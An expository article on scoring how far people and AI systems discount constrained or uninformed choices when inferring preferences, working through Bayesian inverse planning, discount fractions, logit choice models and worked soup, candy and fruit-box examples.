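# Scoring how far a system discounts constrained and uninformed choices when it infers preferences

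## What graded discounting is and what has to be measured

People often infer what someone wants from what that person chooses, and AI systems now do the same. How strongly a choice indicates a preference depends on the circumstances. A person who had only one option, did not know what the options were, or was choosing in front of their boss might well have chosen the same thing whatever they wanted. *Discounting* a choice means treating it as weaker evidence of a preference because something other than the preference could explain it. Discounting is *graded* when the amount varies with the strength of the constraint, ignorance or pressure. Measuring it means testing whether an observer discounts by the right amount, which requires a way to determine that amount.

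### One choice in four versions

Suppose Maya comes back from a canteen counter with a bowl of lentil soup, and an observer wants to know whether she prefers lentil soup to chicken soup. Here are four ways she could have ended up with the lentil soup.

- **Free choice.** Both soups were on the counter, she knew both, and nobody was paying attention to her.
- **Single option.** The chicken soup had run out, and she had to eat something.
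- **Uninformed choice.** The canteen was abroad and she reads the language badly, so she may have mixed up the two pots.
- **Choice under pressure.** Her manager, who was paying, had just recommended the lentil.

She takes the same bowl each time, but a system should not infer the same thing about her preferences. Her free choice is good evidence that she prefers lentil, while her choice when the chicken pot is empty is no evidence at all. The cases with the foreign sign and the pushy manager fall somewhere between, depending on how well she can read the sign and how much she cares what her manager thinks.

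Small children make some of these distinctions. Three- and four-year-olds infer a preference from a single action unless the action is constrained, according to *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016). Four- and five-year-olds also distinguish informed choices from uninformed ones, which show only the chooser's best guess about what she will like. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues told children of that age about two puppets who had picked the same exotic fruit. One puppet knew the fruit and the other had never tasted it. One then said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!", and all 16 children matched the "Yum!" to the puppet who knew the fruit.

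Findings like these show that observers infer less from a constrained or uninformed choice, but not how much less, which has to be calculated.

### Working out the right amount

*Bayes' rule* is a theorem of probability about how evidence should change a belief. The belief before the evidence is the *prior*, and the belief afterwards is the *posterior*. To calculate the posterior from the prior, the observer has to know how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. When the evidence is a choice, the observer gets those probabilities from a *choice model*, a rule that gives the probability of each choice given a person's preferences, beliefs and options.

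Take two hypotheses, that Maya prefers lentil and that she prefers chicken, with a prior of 0.5 on each. Let the choice model be that people who choose freely take the soup they prefer nine times in ten. (The tenth time they are distracted, or fancy a change.) Then the posterior probability that Maya prefers lentil, after a free choice of lentil, is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90.

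The numerator is the probability that she prefers lentil and takes it, and the denominator is the probability that she takes it whatever she prefers.

The other versions change only the choice model. If lentil is the only soup, she takes it with probability 1 whichever soup she prefers, so the posterior stays at 0.50. For the foreign sign, suppose she has a 70 percent chance of telling the pots apart and otherwise swaps them. Someone who prefers lentil then gets it with probability 0.66, either by reading the sign correctly and following her taste (0.7 × 0.9) or by misreading it and slipping (0.3 × 0.1). Someone who prefers chicken gets lentil with probability 0.34. For the manager, suppose that 98 percent of people who prefer lentil and 42 percent of people who prefer chicken take the lentil after hearing the recommendation.

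| Version | Takes lentil if she prefers lentil | Takes lentil if she prefers chicken | Posterior that she prefers lentil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Under pressure | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Uninformed | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Single option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The inputs are invented, and the posteriors would differ if Maya were shyer or better at languages. But they show why testing only the direction of the discount is too easy. Suppose a system answers 0.85 in every version except the free one. It passes because every answer is below 0.90, but its answers are too high by 0.15 under pressure, 0.19 for the foreign sign and 0.35 for the single option. A system that answers 0.50 in all three also passes, even though it ignores real evidence in two of them. Checking the order as well does not fix the test, because answers of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 are in the right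 order but show almost no discounting.

Running a choice model backwards in this way is called *inverse planning*. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision, where the brain works back from an image to the scene that produced it. Both problems are ill-posed. In inverse planning, many combinations of beliefs and desires would produce the same behaviour, so the observer can choose among them only by making strong prior assumptions about what people tend to want and how they plan.

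Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, applied the same idea to one-off choices between bundles, such as bags of candy. In one of their worked examples, four choices of a bag containing candy X differ in how much evidence they give that the chooser likes X. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with 1 somewhat more likely, so the expected value of X before any choice is 1.40. If both bags on offer contain X, taking one of them leaves the estimate at 1.40. Taking a bag with X and A over a bag with only B raises it to 1.45. Taking X alone over A alone raises it to 1.51, and taking X alone when A and B are also on offer in separate bags raises it to 1.56.

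### Where the idea comes from

The idea of discounting predates the arithmetic and comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, trace it to Edward Jones and Keith Davis in 1965 and then to Harold Kelley. Under Kelley's *discounting principle*, observers should not credit an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is also present. Gilbert and Malone give the example of a balloon that rises on a windy day. Observers should not conclude that it contains helium, because the wind could have lifted it.

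Kelley thought that how much to discount one cause when another is present depends on how the causes combine. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) point out in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* that he expected complete discounting only where either cause would have been enough alone, yet much of the later literature took complete discounting as the standard everywhere. By that standard, people show a *correspondence bias*, a tendency to infer an attitude from behaviour they know to be constrained. For example, readers of essays on Fidel Castro attributed the essay's view to writers they knew had been given no choice about it. Walker and colleagues reply with the example of a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while a stern attendant watches. Some people would give nothing even then, so the gift is still some evidence of generosity, and an observer who treated it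 as no evidence would also be making a mistake. Deciding whether people are biased therefore requires knowing how much they should have discounted, and Kelley's principle doesn't specify an amount.

Probability theory has its own version of the principle, *explaining away*, in which finding that one cause of an event is present lowers the probability of another. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of a lawn owner who finds the grass wet and assumes that the new sprinklers came on overnight, then reads that it rained and becomes less sure. Rain doesn't stop sprinklers, but it removes some of the reason for believing they came on. In Maya's case, the manager corresponds to the rain and her taste for lentils to the sprinklers. The effect is common but not guaranteed. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, note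 that confirming one cause can also *raise* belief in another, depending on how the two interact, so the direction of the effect also has to be computed.

Here, "discounting" means any reduction in belief in the first cause, large or small. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report a narrower usage, in which "explaining away" means that this belief returns to its level before anyone saw the effect, and "discounting" means that it falls below that level.

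### The discount fraction

To compare observers it helps to have one number for how much of the evidence they took away. The *discount fraction* is a working index coined here for that purpose, not an established statistic:

discount fraction = (judgment after the free choice − judgment after the constrained choice) / (judgment after the free choice − baseline judgment).

The baseline judgment is what the observer believes about the preference before seeing any behaviour. For the manager's recommendation, the judgment is 0.90 after the free choice, 0.70 after the constrained choice and 0.50 at baseline, so the fraction is (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5. The pressure should halve the choice's effect on the observer's belief. The fraction is 0.6 for the foreign sign and 1 for the single option, which is complete discounting. An observer who ignores the circumstances scores 0.

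The index has several weaknesses, and the worst is that its denominator can be very small. If a free choice moves the judgment only from 0.50 to 0.54, a fluctuation of 0.02 in the constrained judgment changes the index by 0.5. Such cases provide almost no information about discounting and are better left out.

The fraction can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the constrained judgment falls below the baseline. In Maya's case, a judgment of 0.45 would give 1.125. Khemlani and Oppenheimer call it unclear whether going below the baseline is ever optimal. It can be optimal if the constraint is itself informative. For example, if the manager recommends the lentil only to people already reaching for the chicken, the recommendation suggests that Maya prefers chicken. The fraction turns negative when someone resists the pressure. Had Maya taken the chicken against her manager's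 advice, the posterior that she prefers chicken would be 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.02), or about 0.97, which is higher than a free choice of chicken would justify.

The fraction also depends on the prior. If the prior that Maya likes lentil is 0.80 and the choice model is unchanged, the correct fraction under pressure drops from 0.50 to about 0.40. The evidence is equally weak in both cases, but there is less room to move near the top of the probability scale. Converting the judgments to log odds (the logarithm of the probability for, divided by the probability against) removes this dependence when there are two hypotheses, and the fraction is then 0.61 whatever the prior. However, log odds are infinite for answers of exactly 0 or 1, which both people and language models often give. The system and the reference have to be on the same scale.

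### What a score needs

Calculating the fraction requires *matched cases*. Each case needs a free version, a constrained version and a version with no behaviour in it, alike in everything else. If only the constrained version describes Maya as a vegetarian, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraint. Seeing one case also shouldn't affect how a judge answers another. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, showed 133 children aged 5 to 12 a series of three characters picking toys. When the alternative toy was merely hard to reach, children who saw only constrained characters became less sensitive to the constraint over the series. Children who first saw two characters with a real choice were more sensitive to the constraint on the third. A judge's answer therefore depends partly on what came just before, so showing the free and constrained versions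 side by side gives the judge a hint.

The system must next judge all three versions on a scale fine enough to show degrees, so a yes or no to "does she prefer lentil?" is not enough. Scoring also requires a *reference*, the answer that counts as right, and a *statistic* that summarizes how far the judgments are from the reference over many cases. Judgments in the right order can score well on correlation, but they must also be the right size to be well calibrated.

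The hard part is choosing the reference, because there are two candidates. The *normative reference* is the judgment that inverse planning yields under stated assumptions, like the last column of the table above. The *human reference* is the distribution of judgments that human raters give on the same cases. The two often agree. Jern and colleagues had students rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for candy X, and their model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98. But the model tied choices with only one bag on offer and choices with X in every bag, because both are equally uninformative about X. The students ranked the single-bag choices lower, perhaps because it was so obvious that nobody had chosen anything.

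Neither reference can simply replace the other. The normative one is only as good as its assumptions, and everyday cases seldom come with base rates. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models a set of questions about two independent causes of one effect, which 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier study. They measured explaining away as the drop in the probability of one cause, given that the effect occurred, when the other cause was present rather than absent. The students averaged about 0.1, and most of the models scored well above that. Dettki and colleagues count the students' weak explaining away as a bias. But the questions didn't specify how common the causes were, so there was no single correct value against which to judge either group. Human ratings would provide a reference value, but they would also build any human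 bias into the standard.

### Why AI systems need the test

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes the predominant approach to alignment as training large models to predict human choice data, and observes that the resulting changes to a model's weights need not match what people would consider a reasonable inference from a choice. Some choices in such data are constrained or uninformed. A rater who has to pick between two bad answers is close to having only one option, and a rater who picks the more confident answer because she cannot check either is making an uninformed choice. The same paper finds that language models give reasonable explanations for a choice when asked in words, so they may have relevant knowledge that the training does not use.

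Asking a model in words doesn't guarantee that it will discount correctly either. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) described a person to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The person walks past an open Chinese restaurant until the Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The natural reading is that this person likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. The model had to divide its belief among 20 hypotheses, so an even split would have put 5 percent on each. Asked directly, it put 1.2 percent on the natural reading. When the researchers had the model estimate how likely each action was under each hypothesis and then applied Bayes' rule, the natural reading got 48.4 percent. They also ran a version in which the Japanese restaurant was open and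 the person turned back anyway, which should be strong evidence against a preference for Japanese food. Asked directly about that version, the model put 1.9 percent on the same hypothesis, slightly more than when the restaurant was closed.

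## Computing the right amount when options were limited

The posteriors for Maya's lunch depended on invented figures for how often people take each soup. When the menu is the only constraint, a choice model can instead derive these figures from how much the chooser values each item and which items were on offer. The candy model of Jern and colleagues does this, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

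### From preferences to choices and back

In the model, each candy has a *utility*, a number for how much the chooser values it. Utilities are *additive*, so a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of the candies in it.

As with the soups, people do not always take what they value most, often for reasons that the observer cannot see. The model therefore gives every bag some chance, and bags with higher utility a better one. The formula is the *logit* choice rule, which economists also use to estimate what consumers want:

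probability of choosing option j = exp(Uj) / (exp(U1) + exp(U2) + … + exp(Un)).

Here Uj is the utility of option j, n is the number of options, and exp(U) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power U. With two options, the better one has a 73 percent chance of being chosen if its utility is one unit higher and an 88 percent chance if it is two units higher.

The observer does not know the utilities and therefore starts with a prior over them, then applies Bayes' rule as in Maya's case. Each hypothesis is now a set of utilities instead of a hypothesis about soup.

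This gives a probability for every possible set of utilities, but a test needs a single number. Jern and colleagues compare two ways to get one. The first is the mean utility of candy X across all the sets, weighted by their posterior probability. The second is the probability that X is the favourite, meaning that no other candy has a higher utility.

### The small example in full

Suppose each candy is worth 1 to the chooser with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, independently of the other candies. The chooser sees three bags, containing candy A, candy B and candy X, and takes X.

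| Value of A and B | Value of X | Prior | Chance of taking X | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 1 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| both 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 0.083 | 0.249 |
| one 1, one 2 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.061 | 0.183 |
| one 1, one 2 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.422 | 0.081 | 0.243 |
| both 2 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| both 2 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.064 |

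In the second row, for example, the chance of taking X is exp(2) / (exp(1) + exp(1) + exp(2)) = 0.576. The products add up to 0.333 because the three candies start out alike. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

X is worth 2 in the second, fourth and sixth rows, which have a combined posterior of 0.556. Its mean utility is therefore 1 × 0.444 + 2 × 0.556 = 1.556, up from 1.40 before the choice. The other readout is the probability that X is a favourite, counting ties. X is a favourite when it is worth 2 or when all three candies are worth 1, so this probability is 0.556 + 0.216 = 0.772, up from 0.616.

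The same calculation works for other menus. The discount fractions below are calculated from unrounded means, with the choice from three separate bags as the free choice and 1.40 as the baseline.

| Choice | Mean utility of X | Discount fraction | Probability that X is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over A and over B | 1.56 | 0 | 0.77 |
| X over A | 1.51 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| X with A, over B | 1.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
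| X with A, over X with B | 1.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| X, with nothing else on offer | 1.40 | 1 | 0.62 |

With a single option, the formula's numerator and denominator are equal, so the chance of taking X is 1 whatever X is worth. The discounting is therefore complete, as with Maya's only soup, regardless of the prior or the logit rule. When X is in both bags, its utility cancels out, and the choice is evidence only about A and B. When only the chosen bag contains X, along with A, the choice is partly discounted as evidence about X, because the chooser may have wanted the A.

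The result in the last row holds only if the chooser had to take something. Suppose instead that she could have gone without, an option with utility 0. Someone who values X at 1 then takes it 73 percent of the time, and someone who values it at 2 takes it 88 percent of the time. The mean utility of X is then 1.45, and the discount fraction is 0.71 instead of 1. A test item in which "only the lentil soup was left" therefore has no definite answer unless it also specifies whether Maya could have skipped lunch.

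### Longer menus

For their actual predictions, Jern and colleagues let utilities take any value and used a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. They couldn't list every possible set of utilities, so they drew 20 million sets at random from the prior and calculated the chance of the observed choice under each. The mean utility of X is the average of its value across the draws, weighted by those chances. The method works for any prior and any choice rule.

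Their results show how the discount grows as a menu shrinks. The chooser takes X each time, and every alternative is a single candy in its own bag. The approximate fractions below treat the choice with four alternatives as the free choice.

| Alternatives to X | Mean utility of X | Discount fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.88 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 1 |

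Most of the evidence a choice gives about preference comes from the chooser having at least one alternative. An observer who discounted in proportion to the number of missing options would apply a discount of 0.75 when one alternative remained, which is far too much.

The number of options is also a poor guide when the bags differ in size. In a choice between two bags, taking a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with only one candy leaves the mean at 4.00 to two decimal places, since almost anyone would do the same. Taking X alone over a bag with four other candies is also a choice between two bags, but it raises the mean to 5.73, more than any menu in the table does.

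### Shortcuts that fail

Two shortcuts each skip part of the calculation. One uses only the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the choice if X were the favourite. The other uses only the *surprise*, or how improbable the choice was overall, on the theory that surprising choices need a strong preference to explain them. Jern and colleagues measure surprise as 1 divided by the overall probability of the choice.

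| Choice | Likelihood | Surprise | Likelihood × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over A and over B | 0.42 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| X over A | 0.59 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| X with A, over B | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| X with A, over X with B | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| X, with nothing else on offer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The likelihood gets the order badly wrong. It is highest when X is the only option, because someone who loves X would certainly take it. Someone who hates X would take it too, but the likelihood doesn't include that case. Psychologists call this mistake *pseudo-diagnostic inference*, which means checking how well behaviour fits one disposition without checking how well it fits the others.

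Surprise fails in a different way, because a choice can be surprising without being evidence about X. Taking a bag with X and A over a bag with X and B is exactly as surprising as taking X over A, but only the second choice is evidence about X. If four bags all contain X, the surprise of any choice rises to 4, but the choice still gives no evidence about X.

Multiplying the two gives the factor by which the choice should multiply the probability that X is the favourite. For the top row, this is 0.616 × 1.25 = 0.77. Jern and colleagues compared the shortcuts and the full calculation with the students' ranking of 47 choices. The correlation was −0.51 for the likelihood, 0.74 for surprise and 0.98 for the full calculation.

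Rules of thumb can't replace the calculation either, because they can conflict. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson tested two rules, that a choice is stronger evidence of liking X when the chosen option has fewer other attractions and when the chooser gave up more. Suppose Lee chooses a bag with candies X and A over a bag with B and C and a bag with D and E, while Rachel chooses a bag with only X over a bag with only C and a bag with only E. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's bag had no other attractions. Newtson could not predict which difference should matter more. If each candy is worth 1 or 2 as before, the mean utility of X is 1.556 for Rachel and 1.545 for Lee, so Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence.

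### What the calculation assumes

A tester who uses these numbers as the right answers has to defend the assumptions behind them. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects two of the discount fractions in the small example.

| Change | X over A | X with A, over B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| High utilities are rarer (prior of 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Choices are noisier (utility differences count half) | 0.27 | 0.52 |
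| Choosers never slip (and split ties evenly) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| X and A are worth 1 extra together | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| The readout is the probability that X is the favourite | 0.29 | 0.77 |

**The prior** hardly affects the fractions. Making high utilities rare lowers the judgments a great deal (the mean for X with A over B falls from 1.45 to 1.12), but the baseline falls too. The tester should still set the prior by a rule that does not involve the ratings. An earlier paper by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, set the mean at twice the standard deviation, so that only about 2 percent of candies would be unpleasant. Another option is to state in the case how popular each item is.

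**The noise level**, meaning how often people take something other than what they value most, matters much more. For the bag with X and A, the right fraction runs from 0.52 to 0.92 depending on how consistent choosers are. The logit formula above has no separate setting for noise, but the scale of the utilities has the same effect. Doubling all the utilities doubles the gaps between them, so the chooser takes the best option more often. Picking a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore also sets a noise level.

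Agreement with human rankings is little help in finding the right level. Jern and colleagues varied the mean and spread of the prior widely, and the rank correlations hardly changed. They also report that a model in which choosers never make mistakes gives nearly the same predictions for the 47 choices as one in which they sometimes do. To distinguish the two models, they needed a new experiment, in which 30 people compared cases such as someone making the same choice once and someone making it several times. If choosers never make mistakes, the repetitions add no evidence. The participants treated them as further evidence, so they evidently expected choosers to make some mistakes, though the experiment does not show how often.

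The simplest way to set the noise level is to state it in the case, for instance by saying that nine in ten people who prefer lentil take it when both soups are available. If there is a series of choices by the same chooser, the tester can estimate the noise level from them instead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by fitting preferences together with sources of error, such as lapses and a habit of repeating earlier actions. The likelihood of each candidate explanation is the product of the probabilities it gave to the observed decisions. The estimate is independent of the ratings because it uses the choices themselves, not anyone's judgments about them.

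**Additivity** fails when having one item changes the value of another. Jern and colleagues mention chips and salsa, which are better together, and ice cream and tomatoes, which are worse. If X and A are worth an extra unit as a pair, the right discount for taking them together rises from 0.70 to 0.86, because the combination gives another reason to take the bag. Test items should use unrelated goods or offer one good at a time.

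The reported quantity has to match the question. Something like the mean utility answers "How much does she like X?", while a probability answers "Is X her favourite?" The two measures mostly give the same ranking for pleasant things, but they can disagree for unpleasant ones. Jern and colleagues give an example with electric shocks at different places on the body. Someone who accepts shocks A and X together to avoid shock B probably finds both bearable. Someone who picks X from three single shocks may hate all three and find X the least bad. With utilities of −1 and −2, the mean utility of X is slightly higher for the person who took two shocks (−1.24 against −1.25), but the probability that X is the most tolerable is higher for the person who picked one (0.81 against 0.79).

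The calculation also assumes that the observer knows what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that learn from human choices while being wrong about the set the human chose from. Some of these errors change what the robot infers and how well it then performs, while others are neither helpful nor harmful on average. The candy example has both kinds. An observer who believes that A was available when it had run out gets 1.51 instead of 1.40. An observer who believes that there was one bag with X in it, when there were two and both had X, still gets 1.40.

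### How much the choice rule matters

The logit rule is an assumption, so Jern and colleagues also tried two replacements. The *probit* rule uses a normal distribution for the hidden influences on a choice, which differs slightly from the distribution used in the logit rule. The *linear* rule makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to its utility. Jern and colleagues then correlated each version's ranking with the human ranking.

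| Items | Logit | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candies | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Electric shocks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The choice of rule makes almost no difference for candies, but the linear rule does clearly worse for shocks. It is awkward for unpleasant things because, with negative utilities, a simple proportion would make the worse option more likely. Jern and colleagues had to reverse the formula, then add an exception because it would otherwise give a person with only one option a zero chance of taking it.

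These correlations only compare orders. In the small example, the linear rule puts the choices in the same order as the logit rule and gives similar discount fractions, 0.28 and 0.75. But a free choice of X raises the mean to 1.51 under the linear rule and 1.56 under the logit rule, so the same choice counts for about 30 percent less under the linear rule. A tester who scores the size of the raw judgments would therefore get different results from the two rules, even though the candy rankings barely distinguish them. Zilker (2022), in *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*, found that subtle differences between choice rules can affect how easily researchers can tell competing models of choice apart. It is therefore worth checking, before collecting data, that the chosen rule gives clearly different predictions for an observer who discounts correctly and one who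 does not.

The logit rule also counts duplicates as real alternatives, a known flaw that matters directly when options are limited. In the standard example, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and then the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Choosing to drive reveals no more about the commuter's preferences than it did before, but the logit rule treats it as stronger evidence. In the candy example, adding a second bag of A raises the mean utility of X from 1.51 to 1.55, nearly as much as adding a bag of something new. Test writers should avoid near-duplicates or use a rule, such as probit, that can allow for them.

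### The objection that modellers choose the model afterwards

With so many choices to make, a researcher could keep adjusting the model until it matched the data. In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made this objection to probabilistic models of thinking in general. They argued that researchers might report only the tasks on which people look rational, and might pick whichever version of the model happened to fit. One of their examples was Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's model of how listeners work out which object a speaker means. The model used a rule that gives each word a probability in proportion to its strength, and Marcus and Davis pointed out that other defensible rules would have fitted much worse.

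Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied for the modellers in *Relevant and Robust*. Frank had already given a fuller defence of his own model in a blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014). The model had no numerical parameters fitted to the data, so it could not be overfitted in the usual sense. He and his colleagues had used the same choice rule in a 2009 paper, before this experiment. Direct replications had produced very similar data. He thought the only remaining complaint was that they had tested the model on just one task, which they could remedy by testing it on more.

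In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis agreed that Frank and Goodman's line of work had used one choice rule consistently, but noted that other Bayesian models use other rules, with no general principle for choosing between them. For example, two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball used different rules for very similar tasks, and one of them had four parameters tuned to the data. Marcus and Davis also went back to an infant experiment in which the model considered four hypotheses. They counted 43 hypotheses that were about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 equally well-motivated models. Goodman and colleagues had written that "an optimal analysis is not *the* optimal analysis", which Marcus and Davis thought sidestepped the problem.

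The candy model is fairly convincing as psychology because it had no fitted parameters and Jern and colleagues reported how it performed with other priors and choice rules. But using a model as a standard of truth is more demanding than using it to describe people. If a tester picks the noise level that best matches human ratings, the normative reference becomes a cleaned-up version of the human one and can no longer show that the raters are wrong, which was the reason for having a separate reference.

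The tester can guard against this by publicly registering the prior, the noise level, the choice rule, the treatment of combinations and the readout before anyone sees a rating. Since no principle picks out one set of assumptions, it is better to register several and calculate the right answer under each. Across the changes tried above, the discount for X over A stays between 0.27 and 0.38, while the discount for X with A over B runs from 0.52 to 0.92. A system that discounts X with A over B by 0.6 has not clearly made a mistake, but one that discounts it by 0.1 has, as has one that discounts a forced choice by anything less than 1. The best test items are those whose right answer varies little across the registered assumptions.

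### Simulated choosers

A tester can also get right answers without asking anyone. The tester invents choosers, gives each one a set of preferences, and uses a choice model to generate their choices. An observer sees only those choices, and the tester can compare the observer's guesses with the assigned preferences, which are known exactly.

In the small example, the right discount can be found by counting, without relying on anyone's intuitions. If 10,000 simulated choosers each pick from separate bags of A, B and X, about 3,333 will take X, and about 1,854 of those (56 percent) will value it at 2. If X is the only candy, all 10,000 will take it, and only about 4,000 (40 percent) will value it at 2. An observer who answers 56 percent in both cases is right about the first group and 16 points too high about the second.

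Recent work with language models uses the same method on a larger scale. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares models with an ideal Bayesian assistant that infers users' preferences from their flight choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. Each simulated user has fixed weights for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers.

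This set-up can score how often a model recommends the flight the user really prefers, or how often it recommends the flight the ideal assistant would. The two scores differ because a few choices do not determine four weights, so even the ideal assistant is sometimes wrong. The ideal assistant is the better standard for measuring discounting, because an observer who says "I can't tell" after a forced choice is right to do so and should not lose marks if the chooser turns out to love the option.

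Tsvilodub and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Gemma-2 9B, on the ideal assistant's recommendations and another on the users' true choices. The first copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent. The first copy's uncertainty also matched the ideal assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the second.

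van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe Bayesian inference as the optimal way to make such updates. For simulated users that is safe to say, because the researchers wrote the rule by which the users choose and can give the ideal assistant the same one. It is less safe for real users, whose rule nobody wrote. The simulations in *From Weights to Words* have the same limitation. Each synthetic participant there has a known set of preferences and makes 20 noisy choices between pairs, and the noise follows the very choice model that the inference assumes. A good result shows that the method recovers preferences *if* people choose in that way.

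A tester can find out how much the assumed noise level matters by giving the simulated choosers one rule and the observer another. Suppose the choosers never slip, but the observer still assumes the noise level from the small example. Among choosers who take X from three bags, 78 percent value it at 2, while the observer expects 56 percent. When X is the only candy, the observer correctly expects 40 percent, because nobody could slip. A tester can therefore use simulation to find the cases where a wrong noise level would make the reference inaccurate, but the right level has to come from the choices of real people whose preferences had been measured in another way.

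## Computing the right amount when the chooser was uninformed

The candy model assumes that the chooser knows what is in every bag. People who don't know can only choose by what they expect to get, so an observer inferring their preferences must also consider what they believed. The only change the choice model needs is for the logit rule to use an option's *expected utility* instead of its utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities the option might turn out to have, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks each one is.

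### Two boxes

Box A holds an orange and box B holds an apple. Half the choosers prefer oranges and half prefer apples. Those who know what is in the boxes take their preferred fruit 90 percent of the time. Under the logit rule, odds of 9 to 1 mean that the preferred fruit has a utility of ln 9, or about 2.20, if the other fruit's utility is set at 0.

Now let q be the probability that the chooser gives to the true arrangement, with the orange in A. The only alternative is that the fruits are the other way round. For someone who prefers oranges, box A has an expected utility of 2.20 × q and box B has 2.20 × (1 − q). The logit rule then gives

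probability of taking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.20 × (2q − 1))).

If a chooser who prefers oranges is 75 percent sure of the true arrangement, A is worth 1.65 and B is worth 0.55. The difference is 1.10, which is ln 3, so the odds of taking A are 3 to 1 and the probability is 0.75. Someone with the same belief who prefers apples takes A with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75 that the chooser prefers oranges. The other rows are calculated the same way.

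| Chooser's belief | Takes A if she prefers oranges | Takes A if she prefers apples | Posterior that she prefers oranges | Discount fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the contents (q = 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 75 percent sure of the contents (q = 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| No idea (q = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 75 percent sure of the reverse (q = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.625 |

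The last column uses 0.90 as the judgment after a free choice and 0.50 as the baseline, so the value in the last row is (0.90 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.625.

A system that has learned only to be cautious about uninformed choices is most likely to fail on that row. The chooser got an orange, but she probably took box A because she expected an apple. Her choice is evidence against a preference for oranges, and it would be stronger evidence if she had been more confident in her mistaken belief. A system that answers 0.50 for every uninformed chooser is right when the chooser had no idea what the boxes held, but 0.25 too high when she was misled, as here. If she had been certain that the contents were reversed, the posterior would be 0.10 and the discount fraction would be 2, so testers should not cap the fraction at 1.

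The actual contents of the boxes matter to the calculation only as evidence of what the chooser believed. A test item also has to specify what she thought was in them and how sure she was, because the contents alone don't determine a definite answer.

### How sure, and how often right

The 0.75 in the second row equals the chooser's confidence only by coincidence. If informed choosers took their preferred fruit 99 percent of the time, the posterior for someone 75 percent sure would be 0.91 and the right discount fraction would be 0.17. At 70 percent, they would be 0.60 and 0.48. In log odds, the right fraction is always twice the probability that the chooser gave to the wrong arrangement, regardless of the prior or how consistent choosers are. For someone 75 percent sure, that fraction is 0.5.

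This still depends on the logit rule's assumption that people slip more often when the options seem closer in value. Suppose instead that slips are accidents, so that one chooser in ten picks the wrong box regardless of the stakes. Someone 75 percent sure then picks the better bet 90 percent of the time, just like someone who knows, and the right discount is 0. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* allows for both kinds of error, with one setting for how precisely choices follow the values and another for lapses. A tester with no data to tell them apart should calculate the discount under each assumption.

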